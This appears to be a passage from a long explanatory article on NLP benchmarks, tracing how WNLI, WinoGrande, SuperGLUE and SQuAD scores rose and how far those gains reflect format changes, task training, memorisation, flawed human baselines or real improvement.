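WNLI's examples come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to replace the Turing test. Each schema consists of two sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the question, but people can answer it from everyday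 knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

The pairing protects against some shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gets one sentence in each pair right and scores 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. For example, "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a sentence about a fast racecar overtaking a school bus would be too easy. Trichelair and colleagues later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection break this rule.

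*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the collection of Winograd schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. It also reports that the best of six systems in the challenge's 2016 competition scored 58% on 60 similar pronoun problems.

### How GLUE turned schemas into sentence pairs

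GLUE accepts only single sentences and pairs of sentences, so Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each noun it could refer to and asked whether the new sentence follows from the original. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", paired with "The demonstrators feared violence". The second sentence does not follow from the first, because the councilmen feared violence.

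In this form, the input doesn't indicate that the question is about a pronoun or which other noun the pronoun could refer to. The system has to learn to infer both from 634 training pairs. The 146 test items come from an unpublished set based on fiction books. In 95 of them, the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a program that always gives that answer scores 65.1%. The training pairs are evenly split between the two answers.

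Many first sentences in the development set also appear in the training set, but there the second sentence uses the other noun, so the answer is the opposite. For example, the training set might pair the sentence about the permit with "The city councilmen feared violence", which does follow. A model that memorises "follows" for that first sentence will get the development example about the demonstrators wrong. Such a model can score far below 50%, which makes it hard for developers to tell whether a change has helped.

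In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman reported that BERT and the leading GLUE system, BigBird, both scored 65.1% on WNLI, while people scored 95.9%. On RTE, another task with little training data, BigBird had improved on BERT by 15 points. Many teams had given up on WNLI and submitted the most common answer for every item. Devlin and colleagues left the "problematic" task out of BERT's average. Nangia and Bowman objected to dismissing WNLI in this way. They took the models' failure on a task people found easy as a sign that models struggled when a task had few training examples and no simple cues.

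### Ranking nouns instead of judging sentences

*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) described the first system to beat 65.1%. The researchers first made training examples that needed no human labels. A program searched English Wikipedia for sentences that use the same noun twice, hid the second occurrence and listed the other nouns as wrong answers. It found about 130 million examples, of which the researchers kept 2.4 million. They judged 45% of a sample of 200 to be hard and 45.5% easy. Most of the rest were impossible to solve, such as a sentence about Palmer and Crenshaw that gives no clue which of them had a putter called "Little Ben".

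They then trained BERT-Large to rank the nouns. BERT had already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so this needed no new output layer. If s is the sentence with its blank, c₁ the correct noun and c₂ a wrong one, the loss is

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

with α = 20 and β = 0.2. The first term is BERT's ordinary pretraining loss. The second adds a penalty unless the correct noun is ahead by a margin of β. Suppose that in the sentence with "too large", BERT gives "trophy" a probability of 0.02 and "suitcase" 0.03. The first term is 3.9 and the penalty is 12.1. If training raises "trophy" to 0.04, the first term falls to 3.2 and the penalty disappears.

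The researchers then repeated the training on about 1,300 pronoun problems that undergraduates had written for an earlier dataset with looser rules. Next, they converted WNLI back into a pronoun task. The second sentence in each pair copies part of the first but replaces the pronoun with a noun, so a program can find the pronoun by lining the two up. The program replaces the pronoun with a blank, and BERT ranks the noun from the second sentence against the other nouns in the first. If that noun ranks highest, the answer is "follows". The researchers did not use WNLI's own training examples.

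| Extra training for BERT-Large | WNLI | Original challenge (273 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 61.9 |
| Wikipedia examples | 71.2 | 61.9 |
| Students' problems | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Both | 74.7 | 72.5 |

With the new format alone, BERT answered 96 of the 146 WNLI items correctly, one more than the program that always gives the same answer. The extra training added 13 more correct answers. The original challenge is a fairer test of what BERT learned about pronouns from pretraining, because guessing there scores 50%. Without extra training, BERT scored 61.9% on it, and 60.2% on the sentences that word association does not solve. The standard error is about 3 points, so pretraining had given BERT some ability to resolve pronouns, though not much.

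### RoBERTa's version and the rise to 90.4%

The RoBERTa team adopted the ranking loss two months later. They used SuperGLUE's version of the same examples, which marks the pronoun and one noun in each sentence, and found the competing nouns with a program. Unlike Kocijan and colleagues, they trained on the task's own examples, but only on those where the marked noun is correct, which excluded more than half. An ensemble of these models scored 89.0%. In the July 2019 revision of the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues gave the XLNet ensemble's 90.4% as the best result. T5, a later model from Google, reached 94.5%, two items short of the human score.

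This jump did not require better pretraining than BERT's. A group at Microsoft also reached 89.0% with an ensemble built on BERT, which had been pretrained for less time than RoBERTa. Their system combined the ranking method with a second network that compares the meanings of words.

### Did the format hide an ability?

Researchers may have had to build something specially for WNLI because pretraining had not taught models to resolve pronouns, or because it had and GLUE's format hid the ability.

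Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, tested this by changing only the format and keeping the pretrained model fixed. They used SuperGLUE's version of the task and trained RoBERTa 60 times in each of six formats, with different settings each time. In the format closest to WNLI's, the model is given a sentence with one noun filled in and classifies the sentence as right or wrong. An ensemble of the five best runs scored 67% on the test set, barely above the majority score. With the RoBERTa team's format, in which the model fills a blank and compares the candidate nouns, the score was 86%. The gap is about 28 test items, too many to attribute to chance.

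This strongly supports the second reading, with two qualifications. RoBERTa did better than BERT in the same format, so pretraining mattered too. Some of the benefit also came from showing the model the competing nouns, which let it answer by elimination. Liu and colleagues regard that gain as unrelated to what the task is meant to measure.

In early 2019, OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-2, the successor to GPT, on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and checked which version of the sentence the model gave a higher probability. GPT-2 scored 70.7% with no training on pronoun problems, while the top GLUE systems still scored 65.1% on WNLI.

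### WinoGrande

Once scores approached 90%, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI suspected that the existing test sets were too easy. For *WinoGrande* (2019), they paid crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, to make the sentences more varied. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 remained.

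A filtering program then removed questions whose wording gave away the answer. In some, the pronoun's description matches the tone of the right answer, as when a climber who can manage only beginner walls is "weak". The program represented each question by a vector from RoBERTa and trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random sample of 10,000 questions. A question became a candidate for removal if at least 75% of the classifiers that had not trained on it answered it correctly. The program removed up to 500 candidates at a time and repeated this until few easy questions remained. About 12,000 questions were left, and the researchers put most of the discarded ones back into the training set.

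RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande after training on 41,000 questions, compared with 94.0% for people. With 640 training questions, about as many as WNLI has, it scored 58.6%. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that high scores on earlier datasets probably overstated what models could do. That is plausible, but as with BERT on HellaSwag, some of the gap between the model and people came from the filter used to select the questions.

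WinoGrande was also useful as training data. A RoBERTa model trained on it scored 90.1% on the original challenge, even though that training included none of the challenge's sentences.

| System | Training on pronoun problems | Original challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50.0 |
| BERT-Large | None | 61.9 |
| GPT-2 | None | 70.7 |
| BERT-Large | Students' problems | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa | Students' problems | 83.1 |
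| RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| People (two studies) | | 92.1 and 96.5 |

The best score is 40 points above guessing, and these results show roughly where the gain came from. BERT's pretraining added 12 points, and RoBERTa's better pretraining added another 12. Training on the students' problems added 9 or 10, and training on WinoGrande instead added 7 more. So general pretraining accounts for about 60% of the gain and training on similar problems for about 40%. The split would change if the steps came in a different order, and the RoBERTa models also used a different output format, which may have affected their scores.

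### What the high scores measured

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa model on WinoGrande and tested it on the original challenge. It scored 89.7% when each sentence was counted separately, but 79.4% when it got credit only for answering both sentences of a pair correctly. Across 136 pairs, that means it made 28 mistakes, each in a different pair. In those 28 pairs it chose the same noun both times, although the word that differed between the sentences should have changed its answer. In the other 108 its answer did change with that word, though sometimes perhaps through word association. A model that saw the sentences without the candidate nouns still got 40% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing.

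The creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge no longer think that solving it demonstrates common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that it would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow problem. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources would solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he developed the ranking method. In their retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues accept that both men were right. They add that the challenge was meant for programs that could already resolve pronouns in general, so training a program specifically on Winograd schemas was pointless.

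Later models meet that condition. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models, released between 2022 and 2024, without any training on the task. They scored between 71% and 92% on 100 sentences from the original challenge. The best, a 2023 version of Meta's LLaMA, did about as well as RoBERTa had after training on WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande itself with only a few solved examples in its prompt, whereas RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 41,000 questions. Task-specific training seems to have produced high scores three or four years before general pretraining did so alone.

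Gevers and colleagues also reworded the sentences so that the missing noun came at the end. Scores on the original challenge fell to between 49% and 68%, but the rewording also changed the scoring. On the original sentences, the researchers filled in each noun and measured how probable the following words were. On the reworded ones, they measured the probability of the noun itself, which probably favours short and common nouns regardless of the rest of the sentence.

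A comparison with WinoGrande helps to separate the causes, because the scoring changed in the same way on both tests. Rewording lowered the 18 models' scores by an average of 24 points on the original challenge but only 9 on 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. Some of the difference is because weaker models already scored close to chance on WinoGrande and had little room to fall. Memorisation probably explains part of the rest. The original schemas have been online for more than a decade, and RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58% of them.

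## SuperGLUE: harder tasks chosen after BERT, passed by January 2021

SuperGLUE appeared in May 2019, when its creators' best system scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. RoBERTa reached 84.6 in July 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 89.9 at the end of December 2020. Better pretraining and larger models produced most of this rise. The benchmark's creators also made a fast rise more likely by choosing tasks on which BERT did badly.

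### Choosing tasks that BERT found hard

Wang and colleagues put out an open call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They ran a BERT model on each remaining task and hired people to answer some of the same questions. They removed tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without extensive training. Eight tasks remained, including RTE and a new version of WNLI, the two hardest tasks in GLUE.

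| Task | What the system decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Whether the answer to a Google user's question is yes or no, given a Wikipedia passage | 9,427 |
| CB | Whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause | 250 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences gives the likelier cause or effect of an event | 400 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a paragraph are true | 5,100 |
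| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news story | 101,000 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun | 554 |

One COPA question asks why "my body cast a shadow over the grass", with the choices "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". A WiC question asks whether "board" means the same thing in "room and board" as in "he nailed boards across the windows".

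SuperGLUE's creators screened tasks by BERT's scores, so the initial gap between BERT and people partly reflects their selection. For example, they rejected a test of whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing because BERT scored 91.9% and the hired workers 84%. People led BERT by an average of 20.8 points on the eight tasks the creators kept, but by only 1.4 on the five rejected tasks for which they give comparable scores. A benchmark chosen without looking at BERT would have started closer to the human score and left less room for a large rise.

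Some of BERT's low scores also came from the way its developers used it, so changing that could raise scores without improving a system's understanding of English. On WSC, BERT scored 64.3, slightly below a program that always gives the most common answer. Other teams were already overcoming the same problem on WNLI by changing the format.

Choosing tasks that BERT failed doesn't explain why the gap closed so quickly, though. Those tasks could have been ones that more pretraining doesn't help with. Wang and colleagues expected progress to need "substantive innovations" in several areas of machine learning and thought the remaining gaps would be hard to close.

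To discourage models built around a single task, SuperGLUE's creators preferred simple formats and turned down QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation. They also barred systems from sharing information between test examples, which ruled out the ranking method that teams had used on QNLI. These choices discouraged test-specific engineering, so the success of general methods on SuperGLUE is a little less surprising than it looks. However, every task had to come with public training data, so training on the tasks was part of the benchmark from the start.

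### The scores

The table averages the two metrics for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, as the benchmark does. "BERT+" is BERT-Large with intermediate training on MNLI or SWAG for four of the tasks. Without that training, BERT-Large scored 69.0 overall.

| Task | BERT+, May 2019 | RoBERTa, July 2019 | T5, October 2019 | DeBERTa, December 2020 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
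| CB | 87.6 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 47.1 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | 71.7 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.9 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 71.5 | 84.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

RoBERTa closed 13.1 points of the 18.3-point gap between BERT+ and human performance. Its developers had chosen its pretraining settings using datasets that are not in SuperGLUE, so those choices carried over to new tasks. More than half of the gain came from MultiRC, ReCoRD and COPA. Another 3.1 points came from WSC, where RoBERTa used the ranking format developed for Winograd schemas. It gained almost nothing on WiC.

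### T5: every task as text

T5 is a family of models from Google. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) compared many ways of pretraining a model, then used what they learned to train much larger ones.

BERT needs a new output layer for each kind of task, but T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. A short prefix at the start of the input specifies the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", T5 should write "Das ist gut." For an entailment task, it reads two sentences and writes "entailment" or another of the allowed labels. Any output that isn't an allowed label, such as "hamburger", would be marked wrong, though Raffel and colleagues never saw this happen. The same network, loss function and method of producing answers therefore work for every task.

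T5 also produces text during pretraining. A program removes 15% of the tokens and puts a placeholder wherever one or more in a row are missing. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", it might remove "for inviting" and "last", and T5 has to write out the missing pieces in order. The largest T5 models trained on about a trillion tokens from C4, a 750 GB collection of web pages that the team cleaned with simple rules. One rule removed any page with a curly bracket, since these appear in code but rarely in ordinary English.

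The team trained five sizes, each nearly four times as large as the one before:

| Parameters | SuperGLUE | COPA | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 46.0 | 66.9 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 71.2 | 68.3 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 83.4 | 69.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| 11 billion | 89.3 | 94.8 | 76.9 |

The paper gives the largest model an overall score of 88.9, but the model's eight task results average 89.3, which matches its score on the later leaderboard. Each increase in model size raised the overall score by less than the previous increase. On WiC, however, the two largest increases in size produced the biggest gains.

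Raffel and colleagues also measured several causes of the improvement separately, using the 220-million-parameter model and SuperGLUE's development examples:

| Version of the 220-million-parameter model | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 53.0 |
| Pretraining on 34 billion tokens | 71.4 |
| Pretraining on about a trillion tokens | 73.9 |
| The same, with the team's other changes | 75.6 |

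Always giving the most common answer scores 47.7 on the same examples, so the network scored only about 5 points above that when trained on the labelled data alone. Even a short pretraining run added another 18 points.

The last row of the table helps to show how much the choice of methods contributed. Raffel and colleagues compared their options by scores on SuperGLUE, GLUE, SQuAD, and tests of translation and summarising. SuperGLUE therefore helped to shape T5, but the resulting changes added only 1.7 points at 220 million parameters. Increasing the model to 11 billion parameters added 13 points.

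SuperGLUE scores also supported the decision to build larger models. With about four times the computing, a model four times as large gained 6.7 points, while training for four times as many steps gained 3.4 and an ensemble of four models gained 0.4. But earlier research had already found that larger models did better, so the team would probably have tried them without SuperGLUE.

The final T5 models were pretrained on a mixture of web text and the benchmarks' own labelled examples, so their pretraining was not purely general. Including the labelled examples seems to have made little difference. In tests with the 220-million-parameter model, pretraining on the mixture and then fine-tuning gave a SuperGLUE score of 71.0, compared with 71.4 when the pretraining used only web text. When the mixture excluded the task being tested, the score was 71.7. Pretraining on the labelled examples alone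 gave 65.4.

WSC is the clearest case of fitting to the benchmark. Raffel and colleagues had T5 write the noun that a pronoun refers to, discarded the training examples that didn't identify the right noun (about half), and added about 1,000 pronoun problems from another dataset. For the final results, they fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 on each SuperGLUE task, using smaller batches because the training sets were small.

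### DeBERTa: content and position kept apart

DeBERTa passed the human score with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as the largest T5. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) kept BERT's training task of predicting hidden words but changed how the network represents word order.

BERT adds the vector for a word to the vector for its place in the text, so the two kinds of information are mixed from the start. DeBERTa keeps them separate. Let Hᵢ be the content vector of word i, and P(j|i) a vector for the position of word j relative to word i. The score that determines how much attention word i pays to word j is, in simplified form,

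Aᵢⱼ = Hᵢ · Hⱼ + Hᵢ · P(j|i) + P(i|j) · Hⱼ

The first term compares the words' contents, and each of the others compares one word's content with the two words' relative position. (The network first multiplies the vectors by learned weights and later scales down the total.) For example, the words "deep" and "learning" are more closely related when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences. Their contents might contribute 1.0 wherever they appear. The position terms might add 0.7 and 0.5 when the words are adjacent, for a total of 2.2, and nothing when they are far apart.

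Relative positions are sometimes not enough to predict missing words. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both "store" and "mall" follow "new", so a network that has to predict both words also needs their absolute positions in the sentence. DeBERTa adds these positions just before it makes its predictions.

To test the design, He and colleagues trained a small DeBERTa and their own small RoBERTa on the same text. DeBERTa scored 86.3 on MNLI, compared with RoBERTa's 84.9, and 71.7 on RACE, compared with RoBERTa's 66.8. The only other tests were the two versions of SQuAD, so the evidence for the design did not come from SuperGLUE. Other benchmarks may still have guided the design. He and colleagues describe MNLI as the GLUE task researchers most often use to monitor the progress of pretrained models.

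They then built the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 48 layers, and fine-tuned it for SuperGLUE with a technique they call SiFT. SiFT makes small changes to the word vectors and trains the model to give the same output as it does without them. These changes can make training large models unstable because their word vectors vary widely in size, so SiFT first puts the vectors on a common scale.

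SiFT could work on many tasks, but He and colleagues used it only with their largest model on SuperGLUE. They left a fuller study for later, so its contribution to the score is unknown. Before rounding, the single model averaged 89.88 and humans averaged 89.79. If SiFT added at least a tenth of a point, the single model would not have passed the human score without it.

By 6 January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa models led the leaderboard with 90.3. A system called T5 + Meena was just behind with 90.2.

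### GPT-3: SuperGLUE without fine-tuning

RoBERTa, T5 and DeBERTa were all fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's training examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) instead tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on all eight tasks without changing its weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and, like GPT, was trained to predict the next piece of text. Its input for each question contained 32 solved examples from that task's training set, followed by the question.

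| Task | Most common answer | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| CB | 35.1 | 79.7 | 63.8 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| MultiRC | 30.7 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| ReCoRD | 33.0 | 71.7 | 90.7 |
| RTE | 50.3 | 71.6 | 69.0 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 49.4 |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| Overall | 47.1 | 69.0 | 71.8 |

GPT-3 scored slightly higher overall than BERT-Large, which had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples, and it needed fewer than eight examples per task to do so. The share of DeBERTa's advantage over the most common answer that GPT-3 reached without any weight updates is

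(71.8 − 47.1) / (89.9 − 47.1) ≈ 58%.

This comparison is only a rough guide to how much of the rise required task training, because the models differed in more than fine-tuning. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as DeBERTa and read text only from left to right. It was also given examples from SuperGLUE's training sets, though very few at a time.

GPT-3's results varied by task. It did about as well as the fine-tuned RoBERTa on COPA and ReCoRD. Both tasks ask which words make a plausible continuation or fill a gap, which is close to what a language model learns in pretraining. GPT-3's training data may also have included some of ReCoRD's articles, which come from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even though OpenAI tried several ways of wording the task. It also trailed BERT on CB and RTE, which, like WiC, require comparing two pieces of text. In 2020,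 general pretraining alone could produce a high score on some SuperGLUE tasks, but fine-tuning still made a large difference on others.

### What it means to have passed

The DeBERTa model that passed the human average did worse than people on five of the eight tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that in general a higher average doesn't mean a higher score on every task. DeBERTa's lead depends on MultiRC, where it beat people by 9.1 points. Without that task, people average 93.1, the single DeBERTa model 91.9 and the ensemble 92.3.

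The human score on MultiRC is suspiciously low. T5 had also beaten people by a wide margin on MultiRC and by a smaller one on ReCoRD, and Raffel and colleagues suggested that the metrics for these tasks "may be biased towards machine-made predictions". One of MultiRC's two metrics gives credit for a question only if the reader judges every proposed answer correctly, so a single wrong label in the answer key can lose a careful person credit for the whole question. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues examined claims of superhuman performance and found a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion. The official key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who treats the two phrases alike gets one of them wrong.

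The workers' conditions may also have lowered their scores. The human results come from several groups of researchers, who recruited, paid and scored people in different ways:

| Task | Who produced the human score | Test examples | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, CB, COPA | Majority vote of five trained workers | 100 per task | $23.75 |
| WSC | Majority vote of five trained workers | All 146 | $23.75 |
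| RTE | Majority vote of five trained workers | 500 | $17 |
| WiC | Average of individual scores | 300 | Not stated |
| MultiRC | Majority vote of four native speakers | Part of the test set | Not stated |
| ReCoRD | Crowdworkers | Not stated | $3.60 |

For the four tasks that Wang and colleagues tested themselves, workers first practised on up to 30 examples and checked their answers. Only workers who scored at or above the median could take the real test. People beat DeBERTa on three of these four tasks and had perfect scores on two. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the gap on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell from this comparison. A majority vote might have raised the human score on WiC, since voting tends to cancel out individual mistakes.

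Small samples add more uncertainty. With 100 examples, the human score of 89.0 on BoolQ has a standard error of about 3.1 points. For WiC, with 300 examples and a score of 80.0, it is about 2.3. These two tasks alone give the overall human score a standard error of

√(3.1² + 2.3²) / 8 ≈ 0.5 points.

The single DeBERTa model led the human baseline by less than 0.1 points, and the ensemble led by 0.5. Neither lead is large enough to show that DeBERTa would beat the same kind of workers if they answered the whole test.

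Declerck and colleagues list five later systems that ranked above the human baseline by 2023. At least one of them beat people on BoolQ, CB, MultiRC, ReCoRD and RTE. People still led on COPA, WiC and WSC, though the best system was only 0.6 points behind on COPA. The researchers concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, and that the benchmark's flaws also prevent anyone from using these scores to claim that people are still better.

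SuperGLUE also includes a test that does not count towards the overall score. Experts wrote pairs of sentences to test particular features of language, such as double negation, and teams ran their RTE model on them without any training examples made for this test. BERT+ had a Matthews correlation of 38 and people 77. Four of the five later systems scored between 68 and 73. The fifth, Vega v2, scored −0.4, no better than giving the same answer every time, perhaps because its developers had little reason to work on a test that did not count. The other four results suggest that systems had improved at judging what follows from a sentence, even on examples that did not affect their leaderboard score.

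DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE in the narrow sense that its average score over eight tasks was higher than the published human average. A more cautious reading is that, after training on each task, it did about as well overall as briefly trained workers, with different strengths and weaknesses. Pengcheng He and colleagues did not think their model had reached human-level understanding. They pointed out that people can use what they know from other tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration, whereas DeBERTa needed labelled examples for every SuperGLUE task.

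## Whether the gains held on new test data

A benchmark score can rise because developers tuned their systems to the test questions through repeated testing, because the systems learned the style of one dataset, or because the systems got better at the wider task. To find out which had happened on SQuAD 1.1, Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets and ran more than 100 leaderboard systems on them (*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, 2020).

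### Rebuilding SQuAD's test set

The researchers repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. One test set used 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with the text as it stood around June 2016. The other three used passages from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers then wrote and answered questions using the original web form and instructions, with the same time per paragraph. Each set has about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. Because Stanford had collected whole systems, the researchers could run each one as its developers had submitted it.

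A system's score can differ between two test sets for three reasons. Let S be the original test set and D the full range of questions it samples, and let S′ and D′ be the same for a new test set. In terms of F1,

F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows if developers have tuned their systems to the particular questions in S. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of moving to a different kind of text. The third is the generalization gap, the effect of chance in which questions were drawn for the new sample.

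Suppose a system scores 90 on the original test but would score 89 on all possible questions of that kind. It would score 76 on all possible questions about Amazon reviews, and it scores 76.5 on the actual Amazon sample. The 13.5-point drop from 90 to 76.5 is then 1 + 13 − 0.5.

The new Wikipedia questions give a good estimate of a model's true average score on the original kind of text, which nobody can measure directly, because they come from the same kind of text and the sampling error is only about 0.6 points. BERT-Large scored 92.7 on the original test, 90.8 on the new Wikipedia questions and 80.8 on the Amazon questions. Tuning to the test set can explain at most about 2 of the 12 points it lost on Amazon, and the change of text explains the other 10.

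### No sign of adaptive overfitting

Systems' scores on the original test and on the new Wikipedia questions lie almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of 0.92 when plotted against each other. The scores differ by 1.5 points on average, and the ranking hardly changed. XLNet came first on both tests, and BERT-Large went from eighth to ninth. Repeated testing therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. If it had, later systems should have lost more on the new questions, because their developers had seen more test results.

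The better systems lost slightly more, probably because the new questions are a little harder or noisier at the top of the score range. The drop was 0.7 points for a version of BiDAF, 1.9 for BERT-Large and 2.7 for XLNet. Mild overfitting would produce the same pattern, but people also lost 2.7 points, and overfitting cannot explain their drop. When Miller and colleagues filtered out faulty questions and answers, the systems' scores rose by 0.86 points on average.

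Scores on the development questions also closely matched test scores, even though the answers are public and developers used them constantly to choose between versions of a system. The only exceptions were three systems that had trained directly on the development questions.

### Wikipedia, news, Reddit and Amazon

Scores fell much further when the text came from somewhere other than Wikipedia:

| New test set | Average drop in F1, systems | Drop in F1, people | Slope |
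|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Some of the researchers answered the questions themselves, after practising on 500 questions and comparing their answers with the official ones. They scored 95.1 on SQuAD's development questions, almost 4 points above the leaderboard's human score and level with XLNet's test score. On the Amazon questions, they scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7.

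The slope measures how much of the difference between systems' SQuAD scores carries over to the new data. If one system leads another by 10 points on SQuAD, a slope of 1.36 predicts a lead of about 13.6 points on the Amazon questions. If developers had raised their scores only by exploiting peculiarities of SQuAD's Wikipedia text, the slopes on the other sources would be close to zero. They were near or above 1, so a system that improved on SQuAD usually improved by at least as many points on text its developers had never tested it on.

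The gains made before BERT, with architectures that researchers had designed around SQuAD, also carried over to Amazon product reviews. Between BiDAF and a later version with self-attention and ELMo, F1 rose by 8.7 points on SQuAD and 13.0 on questions about the reviews. From that version to BERT-Large, it rose by another 6.8 and 11.6 points.

Scores on the Amazon review questions started lower than scores on Wikipedia, so they had more room to rise, and a slope above 1 doesn't show that systems' underlying ability improved more on reviews. To allow for this, Miller and colleagues also fitted the lines on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 100%. On this scale, a rise from 80 to 90 counts as 0.44 units and a rise from 50 to 60 as 0.25. The four slopes become 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, so most but not all of the improvement carried over.

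Better systems lost fewer points when the text changed, but all of them lost far more than people did. On the Amazon questions, BiDAF lost 21 points, BERT-Large 12 and the best XLNet variant 9. It isn't clear why the drops were so large. Miller and colleagues compared the test sets by type of answer, sentence structure, paragraph length and the reasoning required, and none of these explained much. On Reddit, for example, the different mix of answer types predicts a loss of 2 or 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Training on five other question answering datasets as well as SQuAD helped one system, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon, but many other systems trained on the same extra data were no more robust as a result.

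Workers wrote all the replication's new questions under SQuAD's original instructions, so any habits those instructions encourage are in the new test sets too. A system that had learned to exploit those habits would keep its advantage, so finding such shortcuts takes a different kind of test.

### Clues in the wording of inference data

MNLI and the similar dataset SNLI both come from crowdworkers who saw one sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits reveal many of the answers. To write a false sentence, workers often added "not" or "nobody", or described an active person as sleeping. To write one that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling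 bamboo sticks was doing it to provide for her family.

Researchers call such clues annotation artefacts. To measure them, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Always giving the most common answer would be right about 35% of the time.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into "easy" ones, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and tested three full systems from before BERT. The best of them, DIIN, scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated these systems. That applies more to the systems' scores than to the progress between them, though. From the weakest of the three to DIIN, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on the easy examples and 8.3 on the hard ones,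 so most of that improvement did not come from the clues the classifier had found.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports similar evidence for a later model, a RoBERTa trained on about 163,000 inference examples from a new dataset and none from MNLI. It still scored about 86% on MNLI, as high as a BERT trained on 943,000 examples from MNLI and SNLI. RoBERTa couldn't have learned patterns specific to MNLI, because it never trained on MNLI's labels. The two datasets do share some patterns, since a version that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 52% to 55% on MNLI, but more than 30 points still depended on reading both sentences.

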